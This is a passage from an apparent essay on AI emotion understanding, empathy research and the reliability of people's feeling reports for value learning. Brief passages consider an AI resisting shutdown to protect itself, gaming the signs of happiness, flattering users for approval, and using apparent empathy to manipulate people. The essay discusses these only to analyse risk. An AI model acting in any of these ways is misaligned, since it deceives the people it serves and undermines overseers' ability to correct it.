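Most tests of this kind measure agreement with a consensus. Researchers write a scenario, experts settle on what the character feels, and a model is marked correct if it gives the same answer. The characters are usually fictional, as in FACET, where a GPT model drafted scenarios for the experts to rewrite. If the character is an 18-year-old who might be embarrassed, there is no real person to ask, so the correct answer is what experts think someone in her position would typically feel.

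This becomes a problem when a real person isn't typical. Suppose two experts both label Ruth's message "anger", but she is mostly ashamed of something she said to her friend. A model that answered "shame" would be right about Ruth but would be marked wrong. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), a paper funded by the AI company Inflection AI, calls emotion labels inherently contestable and says tests should report how far the people who chose the labels agreed. It also argues that a text-only test measures a narrower skill than emotional intelligence, because it leaves out faces, tone of voice and timing.

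A test based on consensus is still useful. A system that couldn't tell why the 18-year-old might be embarrassed would be a poor companion for her, whatever she actually felt. But a system could get every item right by learning what people usually feel, without learning to notice when someone feels differently.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Test scores also don't show how a model arrives at its answers. It might only have learned that certain phrases go with certain labels. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average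 across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector, and they could measure its strength when the model processed other text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one message, a user feels great because some Tylenol has taken the pain away, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing, even though the user still sounded happy.

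The vectors also have a structure that resembles the way people rate emotions. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people, the direction in which the vectors vary most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the resemblance surprising, and think a much simpler analysis of emotion words might show something similar. But it supports the idea that a learner can pick up valence from language whether or not it has ever felt anything pleasant or unpleasant. As in the GPT-4o ratings, the match was weaker for arousal, perhaps because people write more about whether a feeling is good or bad than about how much it stirs them up.

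The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities, and strengthened a vector while the model was reading about some of them. Strengthening "blissful" made the model choose those activities more often, and strengthening "hostile" made it choose them less often. So the vectors help to produce the model's choices and are not just a by-product of emotional text.

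The experiments can't show whether Claude feels anything when these vectors are active, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that they can. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that the vectors help to cause and that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion. The same vectors become active for the user's emotions, for a fictional character's and for the replies Claude is about to give, so when the "terrified" vector is active, Claude may just be representing the fact that someone is in danger. The brain scans of blind people show that a mind can represent how colours relate to each other without ever having seen one. Claude might similarly represent emotions without having felt any, though the experiments don't rule out that it feels something.

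### Where nobody expresses the feeling

Research on pain, colour and language models suggests that a learner who has never had an experience can learn what people put into words about it, but that the learner's errors grow where nobody expresses the feeling. Researchers could test this pattern.

One experiment on Claude gives this pattern only mixed support. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a program to use Claude's internal activity during a dialogue to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had. It was right 71% of the time when the speaker expressed the emotion naturally and 76% when the speaker hid it, so hiding the emotion made it no harder to identify. Accuracy fell to 39% when the speaker talked about a neutral topic, though guessing would have been right only about 7% of the time. But each scenario began by describing what the character felt, so Claude had read about even the hidden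 emotions. The program also worked badly on ordinary documents, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of their data.

The Tylenol message suggests a narrower version of the pattern. Nobody in it expresses fear, but people have written a great deal about overdoses. Danziger's patients, too, could judge injuries that the researchers described to them. Whether a person expresses her feeling now may matter less than whether other people have already described being in her situation. If so, a language model should do fairly well with Ruth's quarrel, because novels and internet forums are full of quarrels. It should do worse with a feeling that people rarely write about, or one that depends on something only Ruth and her friend know.

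To test both versions, researchers would need to replace the experts' labels with reports from the people who had the feelings. Volunteers could record events in their lives, including some that are common and some that people seldom write about, and rate how good or bad each one felt. A system would then rate each event from the volunteer's own words, a neutral description, or a silent video. The researchers should also check whether the system's ratings are too high or too low, since a correlation could miss a consistent underestimate. If the broader version is right, errors should grow whenever the volunteer's own words are missing. If the narrower version is right, the system should make few errors on neutral descriptions of common events, and its errors should come mainly with silent videos and events that people seldom describe. If the errors were about the same in every condition,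 both versions would be wrong.

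## Whether understanding feelings brings concern for them

Suppose a system did well in every condition of that test and could infer, from very little information, how good or bad an event had felt. It could estimate how much the quarrel hurt Ruth, but that alone wouldn't make it help her. A company could use the same estimate to predict when she was most likely to buy something.

### Knowing, sharing and wanting to help

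Psychologists usually distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it, as when someone winces at a friend's burn. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, describe a third part, the motivation to support another person's wellbeing or relieve her suffering. A value learner would need this motivation to last even when helping Ruth meant a lower score from the reward model.

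A confidence trickster who courts widows is very good at cognitive empathy. He has to notice how lonely each woman is, how much flattery she will believe and when she starts to have doubts. Sharing her distress would make his work harder, and he has no wish to help her.

A surgeon wants to help her patient and knows that the operation will leave him sore for weeks, but she stays calm while she cuts. Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, argues that doctors learn to blunt their affective empathy to give objective care, because too much of it can exhaust them and make their care worse. People can also feel affective empathy without helping. A passer-by might find a car accident so upsetting that she hurries away. A man might also badly want to help his grieving brother but misread him completely, and keep visiting when the brother would rather be alone.

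Evidence from brain injuries suggests that cognitive and affective empathy depend on partly different mechanisms. In a study that Newton cites, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, had impaired cognitive empathy but normal affective empathy. Patients with damage to another frontal area, the inferior frontal gyrus, had the opposite pattern.

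In most people, though, empathy and helping go together. Newton describes a consensus that they are linked, and reports that medical students often lose empathy and become more cynical about patients during their training. The calm surgeon may have acquired her wish to help from feelings she had before she first operated. Her case shows that a wish to help can continue without much feeling at the time, but it doesn't show that the wish could have begun without any feeling.

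### Evidence from psychopathy

People with psychopathy tend to be callous and impulsive, to feel little guilt and to behave antisocially. *The anatomy of empathy* calls psychopathy perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder. Researchers have tried to find out whether people with psychopathy are unable to respond to other people's pain, or can respond but normally don't.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013) in which adults with and without psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt. The researchers also did the same things to the participants' own hands, to see how far the brain activity from watching overlapped with the activity from real pain. When the participants only watched, the overlap was weaker in the psychopathy group than in the controls. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the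 clip was feeling, the two groups had similar overlap.

Meffert and colleagues took this to mean that people with psychopathy can respond to someone else's pain but don't do so spontaneously. The review calls that reading somewhat speculative, since the only evidence is brain activity. The experiment doesn't show that the participants felt anything for the person in the clip, or that they would have helped.

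A larger study by Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, points the other way. They scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high for psychopathy, while the men looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined it happening to themselves or to somebody else. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports that men with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula when they imagined somebody else being hurt. Decety and colleagues concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in men with psychopathy, so it isn't clear that telling them to empathise has much effect.

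People with psychopathy are often cited as a warning about AI because they can know what others feel without caring. They show that knowledge isn't enough for concern, but not that a machine without affective empathy would treat people as they do. Antisocial behaviour is part of what psychopathy means, and researchers often recruit participants in prisons, so we would expect the people they study to have harmed others. Weak empathy also can't be the whole explanation for that harm. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, which compared 19 offenders with 20 autistic men and 19 controls, notes that both conditions involve atypical empathy but only psychopathy is markedly antisocial.

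A man with psychopathy also wants things for himself, such as money or excitement, and he can use other people to get them. A machine might not want any of these things. How it uses its knowledge of feelings depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

Meffert's experiment suggests a useful test for machines. A chatbot might correctly identify distress in a message whenever it is asked to, yet ignore that distress when the writer asks only for train times. Researchers could give it the same messages with and without a question about the writer's feelings, and check whether its help changes.

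### A person who can no longer feel

A learner without feelings might still care about people for some other reason. A thought experiment from AI alignment discussions applies this idea to a human.

Suppose a curse takes away all of Ruth's pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Injuries don't hurt, nothing excites or saddens her, and she is never curious. She also can't die, because her wounds heal at once, and she can't lift the curse. It affects nobody else. Ruth can't remember or imagine what it is like to feel good, but she still understands the world, so when her sister laughs, Ruth knows she is enjoying herself. What would Ruth do with her time?

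The philosopher Michael Huemer distinguishes four kinds of motivation: appetites such as hunger, emotions such as anger and love, prudence, and impartial reasons, such as seeing that an act is good or fair. The curse removes Ruth's appetites and emotions, and it leaves her little to be prudent about because nothing can hurt or kill her. If she acts at all, she will act for impartial reasons. The argument is that at least some people in her position would help others, because nothing else would seem worth doing.

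A second case supports this. Suppose Ruth, without any curse, started to enjoy hurting people. She might be tempted, but she probably wouldn't give up her morals altogether. If so, the pleasure of doing right can't be her main reason for doing it.

Whether the cursed Ruth still has a reason to help depends partly on what reasons are. If another person's suffering is a reason in itself, she does, because a child's burnt hand hurts just as much whether or not Ruth winces. Many followers of Hume hold instead that she has a reason to act only if the act serves something she wants. On that view, she has a reason to help only if the curse leaves her with a want that helping would serve. It could, because a want doesn't have to be a feeling. For example, a father still wants his children to be safe while he is asleep.

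It is less clear that she would act on this reason. Nothing would compete with helping, but she might also sit on a bench for years and not mind. Before the curse, when she could still suffer, she learned that suffering matters, and she still believes it. A machine would have to get that belief from somewhere else, perhaps from human writing, which also contains plenty of cruelty.

A bigger difference is that the curse leaves Ruth with nothing else to pursue, while training gives a machine another goal, such as high scores from a reward model. If that goal conflicts with helping people, the thought experiment gives no reason to expect that the machine will choose to help. The thought experiment makes it plausible that some mind without feelings could care about people, but it doesn't show how to build one.

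### Giving machines feelings or needs

Some researchers would rather give machines something like feelings. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things do this through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as body temperature within safe limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the two neuroscientists propose robots that can sense threats to their own existence. Such a robot would have to develop feelings, or an artificial equivalent, to guide it away from danger.

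Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, apply this idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They object that current work on artificial empathy covers only recognising feelings and performing suitable responses. They think leaving out affect promotes sociopathic behaviour, and they propose an AI that is itself vulnerable. An article from USC Dornsife, where Damasio works, adds that today's AI lacks even the fear of consequences for itself that human sociopaths have.

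But fragility only gives a robot a motive to protect itself. The robot would need another mechanism to care about harm to Ruth, and self-protection could lead it to resist people who tried to switch it off.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) sketches how this mechanism might work in people. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that contains innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. The learning part builds its concepts from scratch, so the innate part has no built-in way to identify which pattern of activity means "my friend is unhappy". Byrnes suggests that the brain first learns from its own case, for example that the conscious feeling of stress goes with bodily arousal. When another person comes into view, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. If the concept of stress becomes active at that moment, it is probably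 about the other person, and the learned link passes the information on to the innate drives.

What happens next depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy. One can simplify Byrnes's proposal to a formula for the reward $r$ that a person gets from someone else's feeling:

$$r = a \cdot f \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is how pleasant the other person's feeling seems to be, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is how much seems to be at stake. If Ruth hears that her friend slept badly, $v$ is negative. On most days $f$ is positive, so the news upsets her. On the evening of the quarrel $f$ may be negative, and then the same news pleases her.

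Byrnes describes this part of his theory, which concerns a future brain-like AI and not chatbots, as speculative and oversimplified at best. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he starts with such an AI pursuing its reward with callous indifference to people, and asks what reward function its developers should write instead. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he rejects the idea that they could simply raise it in a loving family. He argues that children bring innate social drives to their upbringing, which the AI would lack unless someone built them in.

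The formula doesn't require $r$ to feel like anything. If Byrnes is roughly right, engineers might give a machine a drive to care about people without giving it conscious feelings. But the drive depends on how people seem to feel, so it is open to the smile argument, in which a machine learns to produce the signs of happiness rather than happiness itself.

### Why feelings might not be enough

Having feelings doesn't reliably make people kind. In Meffert's experiment, adults with psychopathy responded to their own pain much as the controls did, so being able to feel pain had not made them care about others. On Byrnes's account, one circuit produces both compassion and spite, and a machine that copied it faithfully could enjoy the suffering of anyone it treated as an enemy.

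Byrnes thinks this circuit also makes people want to be liked. It is especially active during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them, so people learn to seek the other person's good opinion as well as her happiness. A machine with the same drive might flatter Ruth to win her approval. Engineers could perhaps remove the spite by keeping $f$ positive for everyone, but the drive for approval would remain.

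Human empathy is also partial. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of empathising, and empathise more readily with their own ethnic or religious group. People even break rules of fairness to benefit someone they empathise with. Whom people empathise with can depend on chance. In a study that USC Dornsife describes, participants came to care more about someone when that person's joy was linked to rewards for the participants, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a machine to feel concern, but a machine trained this way might care most about whoever had been useful to it in training.

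If the proposals worked completely, the machine could also suffer. A robot that dreads running out of power is harmed by that dread, unlike one that only registers a low battery and looks for a charger. Developers can run many copies of a system, so one design mistake could cause a great deal of suffering, and they couldn't rely on what the system says to detect it. A defender could answer that indifferent machines might do even more harm to people. That justifies the risk only if a machine needs conscious feeling to care about people, and a drive it doesn't feel wouldn't work as well.

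### The worth of machine empathy

Even if chatbots feel nothing, their sympathy might do people good. Psychologists disagree about how much it is worth.

Perry (2023) argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* that AI lacks what people value in empathy. As Tagesson and Stenseke present her case, someone who knows that a machine wrote a kind message can't sense that anyone shares her pain. Human empathy is also limited and takes effort, so when Ruth's sister spends an hour on the phone with her, Ruth learns that she matters to her sister. A chatbot gives up nothing by talking to her for that long.

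Perry and her student Matan Rubin later ran nine studies with colleagues and more than 6,000 participants. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), people found the same AI-generated replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from what people believed about the author. This supports Perry's claim that the source matters, though people could still have found some support in the replies they attributed to AI.

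Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the worth of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine. Attitudes can also change. In one experiment they cite, people led to believe that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic. But that result also suggests that a company could make a chatbot seem more caring just by describing it that way.

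Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help, setting aside whether AI can have empathy. They cite a study in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of doctors who had answered the same questions on an internet forum, but they point out that these judges were not the patients. They also cite research on recipients, which found that people often tell a virtual agent more because they are less afraid of being judged, and that they feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. In their own trials, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy and didn't favour one group over another.

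None of these measures would distinguish a caring system from a con artist, who can also make people feel understood. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that an AI could use apparent empathy to manipulate people, and they warn that unconditional empathy can encourage harmful behaviour, such as exploiting a partner. Reply A is a milder case, since it comforts Ruth by endorsing her anger. People who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may also find their friends disappointing, and *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that they will seek and give less empathy.

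Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that a chatbot would seem more genuine if it treated its user as more important than anyone else. That might answer Perry's point about mattering to someone, but the chatbot would lose the impartiality that Inzlicht and colleagues consider an advantage.

Perry could be right that people value human empathy more, and Inzlicht could be right that a chatbot's version can still help. Ruth might get relief from reply B at midnight, when her sister is asleep, and still value a call from her sister more. It is still disputed whether that relief depends on her believing that somebody cares. In an online exchange about the paper, Inzlicht wondered whether he and his co-authors had been right to set aside the question of real empathy, since the answer might determine whether people feel cared for.

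## How far people's reports of their feelings can be trusted

People who confide in a chatbot often say they feel better afterwards. The timing of such a report affects what a value learner can conclude from it, because what people feel during an event can differ from what they expected to feel and from what they later remember feeling.

### Experienced, remembered and predicted feeling

Suppose Ruth takes reply B's advice and rings her friend the next morning. She expects the call to be miserable. The first twenty minutes are strained, but then the friend apologises and they spend the last five minutes laughing. A week later, Ruth remembers it as a lovely conversation.

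Ruth's experienced feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant each moment of the call is, and her remembered feeling is how she later judges the call as a whole. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called these experienced utility and remembered utility. Her predicted feeling is how she expected the call to be. Psychologists call this an affective forecast. Rizeq (2024), in *Affective forecasting and psychopathology*, describes affective forecasting as estimating future emotional reactions.

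A chatbot designed to serve Ruth's predicted feelings would never have suggested the call. One that served her experienced feelings might weigh twenty bad minutes against five good ones and suggest a text message instead. One that served her remembered feelings would recommend the call. Ruth hasn't misreported anything, so better reports wouldn't tell the developers which feelings the chatbot should serve. To choose, they need a normative assumption, an assumption about a person's values or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

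By choosing when to ask for ratings, developers also choose whether to measure experienced or remembered feeling, even if they never discuss it. A button that appears right after a reply measures something close to what the user feels at the time, while a survey a week later measures what the user remembers feeling.

There is a case for each. Experienced feeling is what Ruth goes through during the call. But she may live with the memory of the call for years, and it will affect whether she rings next time. When she decides whether to ring, her prediction is all she has to go on, so a system that overrides it replaces her judgment with its own.

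### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed that people will choose to repeat the worse of two experiences because they remember it as better. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the researchers warmed it to about 15 °C, which is still painful but less so for most people. Some students did the longer trial first.

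The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was almost the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. In the longer trial, it then fell by about 2.7 points during the extra 30 seconds.

For a third trial, the researchers let the students choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer one. A student who wanted to minimise his pain would have chosen the shorter trial, since the longer one contained all the same pain and then some more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly dropped at the end, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

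Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but on average they wrongly judged that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Kahneman and colleagues think the students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant. They reject the defense that the students accepted 30 seconds of mild pain in return for a better memory. None of the students mentioned such an advantage, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water.

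The result fits what psychologists call the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and they give little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues do expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people thought it would be.

### What a learner would do with remembered pain

A simplified example shows how this could mislead a value learner. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a short procedure causes pain of 8 out of 10 for 60 seconds. A long one causes the same pain for 60 seconds, followed by pain of 7 for another 30. If $p_t$ is the pain in second $t$, the total pain and the peak-end score are

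$$\text{total} = \sum_t p_t \qquad\qquad \text{peak-end} = \frac{p_{\text{peak}} + p_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

| | Short procedure | Long procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pain | 480 | 690 |
| Average pain per second | 8 | 7.7 |
| Peak-end score | 8 | 7.5 |

A learner trained to minimise remembered pain would pick the long procedure and so prolong the pain. If developers collect ratings during the procedure instead, they have to add them up rather than average them, because the extra seconds at 7 bring the average down too.

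Adding up pain ratings over time works only if the scale has a meaningful zero, so that the learner counts a pain of 7 as worse than no pain. The rewards in RLHF have no fixed zero. From comparisons between painful moments, a reward model could learn that a moment at 7 is better than a moment at 8, and give the first a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. Every extra second of pain would then raise the total reward.

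### The colonoscopy trial

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and many patients find it painful. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly divided 682 patients into two groups. In one, the doctor finished by leaving the tip of the tube at rest in the rectum for up to three minutes, which made the procedure longer but hurt less than what came before.

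Patients in this group reported average pain of 1.7 out of 10 in the last three minutes, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also rated the total discomfort lower afterwards, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

This confirms that a better ending improves the memory, but it isn't clear that the patients who had the gentler ending suffered more than the others. Their procedures lasted 27.6 minutes on average, compared with 26.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average pain was slightly lower, at 3.5 compared with 3.7. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for them and 99 for the others, so their better memories may have been accurate.

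The patients' memories also reflected more than the peak and the end. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33). Its correlation with duration was only 0.10. A learner that relied on such memories could infer roughly how intense the pain had been, but very little about how long it had lasted.

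The best argument for serving people's remembered feelings is that memories affect what people do next. Colonoscopies can catch cancer early, but only if patients come back for them. Over about the next five years, 53% of patients given the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' histories, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors had found. If the effect is real, a little extra discomfort could save some patients' lives.

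That benefit would justify a gentler ending even for a learner that counted only experienced feeling, provided it included effects years later. The case is harder when the only benefit is the memory. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for that reason alone, but that most who had tried both versions would ask for the longer one again. They suggest there may be no simple answer to which preference should count.

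### Errors in predicting feelings

People also misjudge how they will feel. Research by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggests that people tend to overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. If so, Ruth's dread of the phone call is poor evidence of how bad the call will be.

Other psychologists think that part of this error comes from how researchers ask the question. Suppose they ask a woman how unhappy she will be if her candidate loses an election. She may think they mean unhappy about the result. After the election, they ask her how she feels in general, when she may be thinking about something else. Her answer is milder than her prediction, but she was answering a different question. In studies of an election and an exam, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately when both questions were about the event.

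This defends people's skill at forecasting, but it doesn't make their forecasts safe for a value learner to use. Ruth's welfare depends on her whole week, including the hours when she isn't thinking about her friend. A learner that treated an accurate forecast of her feelings about the quarrel as a forecast of her week would still overestimate her misery.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers measure it. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, distinguish absolute accuracy, the difference between predicted and actual feeling, from relative accuracy, the correlation between them. As with ratings of emotional words, Ruth's predictions could be too high every time and still correlate perfectly with how she ends up feeling. She could then use them to choose which of several events to avoid, but not to decide whether avoiding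 one of them was worth giving up a holiday.

### The explanations people give

Ruth's click on reply A doesn't show which of her values led her to prefer it, so a developer might ask her why. Two well-known experiments suggest caution in trusting her answer, even if she gives a plausible reason, such as that A was honest.

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of several pairs of stockings, which were all identical. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned the quality of the stockings, not the position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they offer whatever explanation seems plausible.

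In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People usually failed to notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

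These were quick choices that mattered little to anyone. Ruth would surely notice if someone swapped her friend for a stranger, and she would probably notice if reply B appeared under her thumbs up. But evaluators who compare chatbot replies for hours make many quick choices that matter little to them, much like picking a face. If their employer also asks for written reasons, some of those reasons may describe the replies accurately without being what led to the choice.

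Neither experiment shows that people don't know how they feel. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations and emotions that an observer doesn't. Ruth could be right that reply A made her feel better and wrong about why. A learner should therefore trust her report of relief more than her theory that honesty caused it.

### How people use a scale

A report can also mislead because of how a person turns a feeling into a number. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) separate two worries. One is whether a 6 out of 10 means the same for two people, or for one person a year later. The other is whether each step on the scale stands for the same amount of feeling.

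Serious illness illustrates the first worry. Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10, develops a painful chronic disease, and a few years later rates his life 7 again. He may have adapted and feel as good as before. Or he may feel much worse but now use 10 for a day without pain, where he once used it for the best day he could imagine. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this change in how he uses the scale a response shift.

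A value learner would need to know whether the man has adapted or changed how he uses the scale. A cure may improve his feelings only a little if he has adapted, but it could make him feel far better if he has changed how he uses the scale. In the second case, a system that took his ratings at face value would miss the potential benefit. Healthy people often expect to be less happy with an illness than patients say they are. This difference could come from a forecasting error or from patients using the scale differently.

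### Bond and Lang's argument

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that even if everyone used a scale in the same way, researchers usually couldn't tell which of two groups was happier on average. A scale puts feelings in order but doesn't show how far apart they are.

If two people in one group both rate their happiness as 5, and two people in another group rate theirs as 2 and 7, the first group has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.5. But suppose each person's real happiness is the square of their answer. The four people stay in the same order, but the averages become 25 and 26.5, so the second group is happier. We can't tell from the answers alone whether they should be squared.

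Surveys often offer only three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018) gives the conditions under which such answers rank group A above group B without further assumptions. Nobody in A may choose the lowest answer, and nobody in B the highest. The share of A that chooses the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of B that chooses the middle one. Real groups almost always include a few people at each extreme. Those few could be enormously happier or unhappier than the rest, because the top and bottom answers have no outer limit.

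Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this helps only if the curves are exactly equally wide. If happiness on the bell-curve scale has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, one can stretch the upper end by replacing each value $h$ with $e^{ch}$, where $c$ is positive. Everyone keeps the same place in the order, and the new mean is

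$$e^{\,c\mu + \frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}$$

The variance now affects the mean. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1. With $c = 1$, the new means are about 3.5 for A and 3.7 for B, so the ranking reverses. If the less happy group had the smaller variance, stretching the lower end of the scale instead would also reverse the ranking.

Bond and Lang applied this to nine prominent findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and could reverse all of them, though some reversals required more extreme stretching than others. When a survey offered at least four answers, they could also test whether different groups used the scale in the same way, provided that happiness followed a bell curve or a stretched version of one. In every test, they rejected the assumption that the groups used the scale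 in the same way.

The same problem arises when a company compares two versions of a chatbot by their average satisfaction ratings. If one version mildly pleases nearly everyone while the other delights some users and distresses others, which version wins may depend on how much better a 10 is than a 9 and how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

### Do ratings predict what people do?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, answer sceptics with evidence about behaviour. They reason that if satisfaction ratings were arbitrary, they shouldn't predict whether people later leave the situation they are rating. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over many years. The surveys asked how satisfied people were with their homes, partners, jobs and health, and recorded whether they moved, separated,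 changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year.

People with lower ratings were more likely to do these things, in every country and every area of life. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children, though often by a tiny margin. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the facts explained 8.9%, each combined with the same basic controls. The relationship was also fairly close to a straight line, so each one-point drop went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving across much of the scale.

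This is good evidence that the numbers carry information about people's lives, but weaker evidence that they measure experienced feeling. In the cold-water experiment, the students' judgements of which trial had been less uncomfortable correlated 0.80 with their choices, but many of the judgements were false. The judgements and choices both came from the same distorted memory. In the same way, a woman's rating of her marriage could predict whether she leaves, even if her memory exaggerates the bad days.

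The straight line doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang's objection either. It would show that the steps on the scale were equal if the chance of leaving rose in direct proportion to unhappiness, but nobody knows whether it does. If the ratings and the chance of leaving were both distorted in the same way, the graph would still be straight. Kaiser and Oswald also rely partly on comparing the same person across different years. This makes the prediction more convincing, but it can't show that one person's 7 equals another's.

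Kaiser and Lepinteur argue that sceptics should ask how unequal a scale's steps would have to be to overturn a result, and whether people really use scales that unevenly. Their measure of this unevenness is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. In their experiments, most people were close to 0 and extreme values were rare. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, had already argued that results can reverse only if people use the scale very unevenly.

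Kaiser and Lepinteur then repeated the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any spacing between the points on the answer scale is allowed, about 60% of the results can change sign, so that a factor that seemed to make people happier might seem to make them less happy. With the spacings that their experiments make plausible, about 25% can. The relative sizes of effects are much less certain than their signs. Unemployment almost certainly lowers satisfaction and income almost certainly raises it, but estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job vary a great deal even under plausible spacings.

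Their approach changes only the distances between answers. Bond and Lang also worry about people who give the same answer but feel differently, and Bond told Purdue University (2019) that these surveys can't show such differences in intensity. Kaiser and Lepinteur think this matters little in practice, because they got nearly identical results when they let people answer on a continuous scale. But two people who choose the same point on a continuous scale may still feel differently.

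### What reports are good for

Ratings are most useful for comparing one person's feelings over a short time. If Ruth rates her mood at 3 before she writes to the chatbot and 6 afterwards, the learner can reasonably conclude that her mood improved, because she probably hasn't changed what she means by a 6 in between. This comparison doesn't depend on how other people use the scale. If the same happens with many users, the developers have some reason to think the replies help in the short term, provided users aren't just being polite and the chatbot hasn't influenced how they answer.

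Using ratings for trade-offs is riskier. Suppose one reply would raise Ruth's mood by three points tonight and a duller one would raise it by one point a day for a week. Adding up the points favours the duller reply by 7 to 3, but adding them is valid only if three points at once are worth exactly three times as much as one. Ruth can say which she would prefer, but her answer would be a prediction and could be wrong in the ways predictions often are.

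Low ratings are also a useful warning. Someone whose job satisfaction falls sharply is more likely to quit, whatever the exact distances between points on the scale. A system that noticed such a fall could ask her what was wrong before trying to raise her rating.

Since no single question covers all three kinds of feeling, developers could ask about the same event at different times and keep the answers separate. Researchers already ask people how they feel at random moments of the day, and *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposes using the time people take to answer as further evidence. Ruth might say during the call that it is painful, and a week later that she is glad she made it. If the developers combined those answers into one middling score, the learner couldn't tell her call from a dull one that she neither minded nor remembered.

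## Why the same reports fit many different feelings and values

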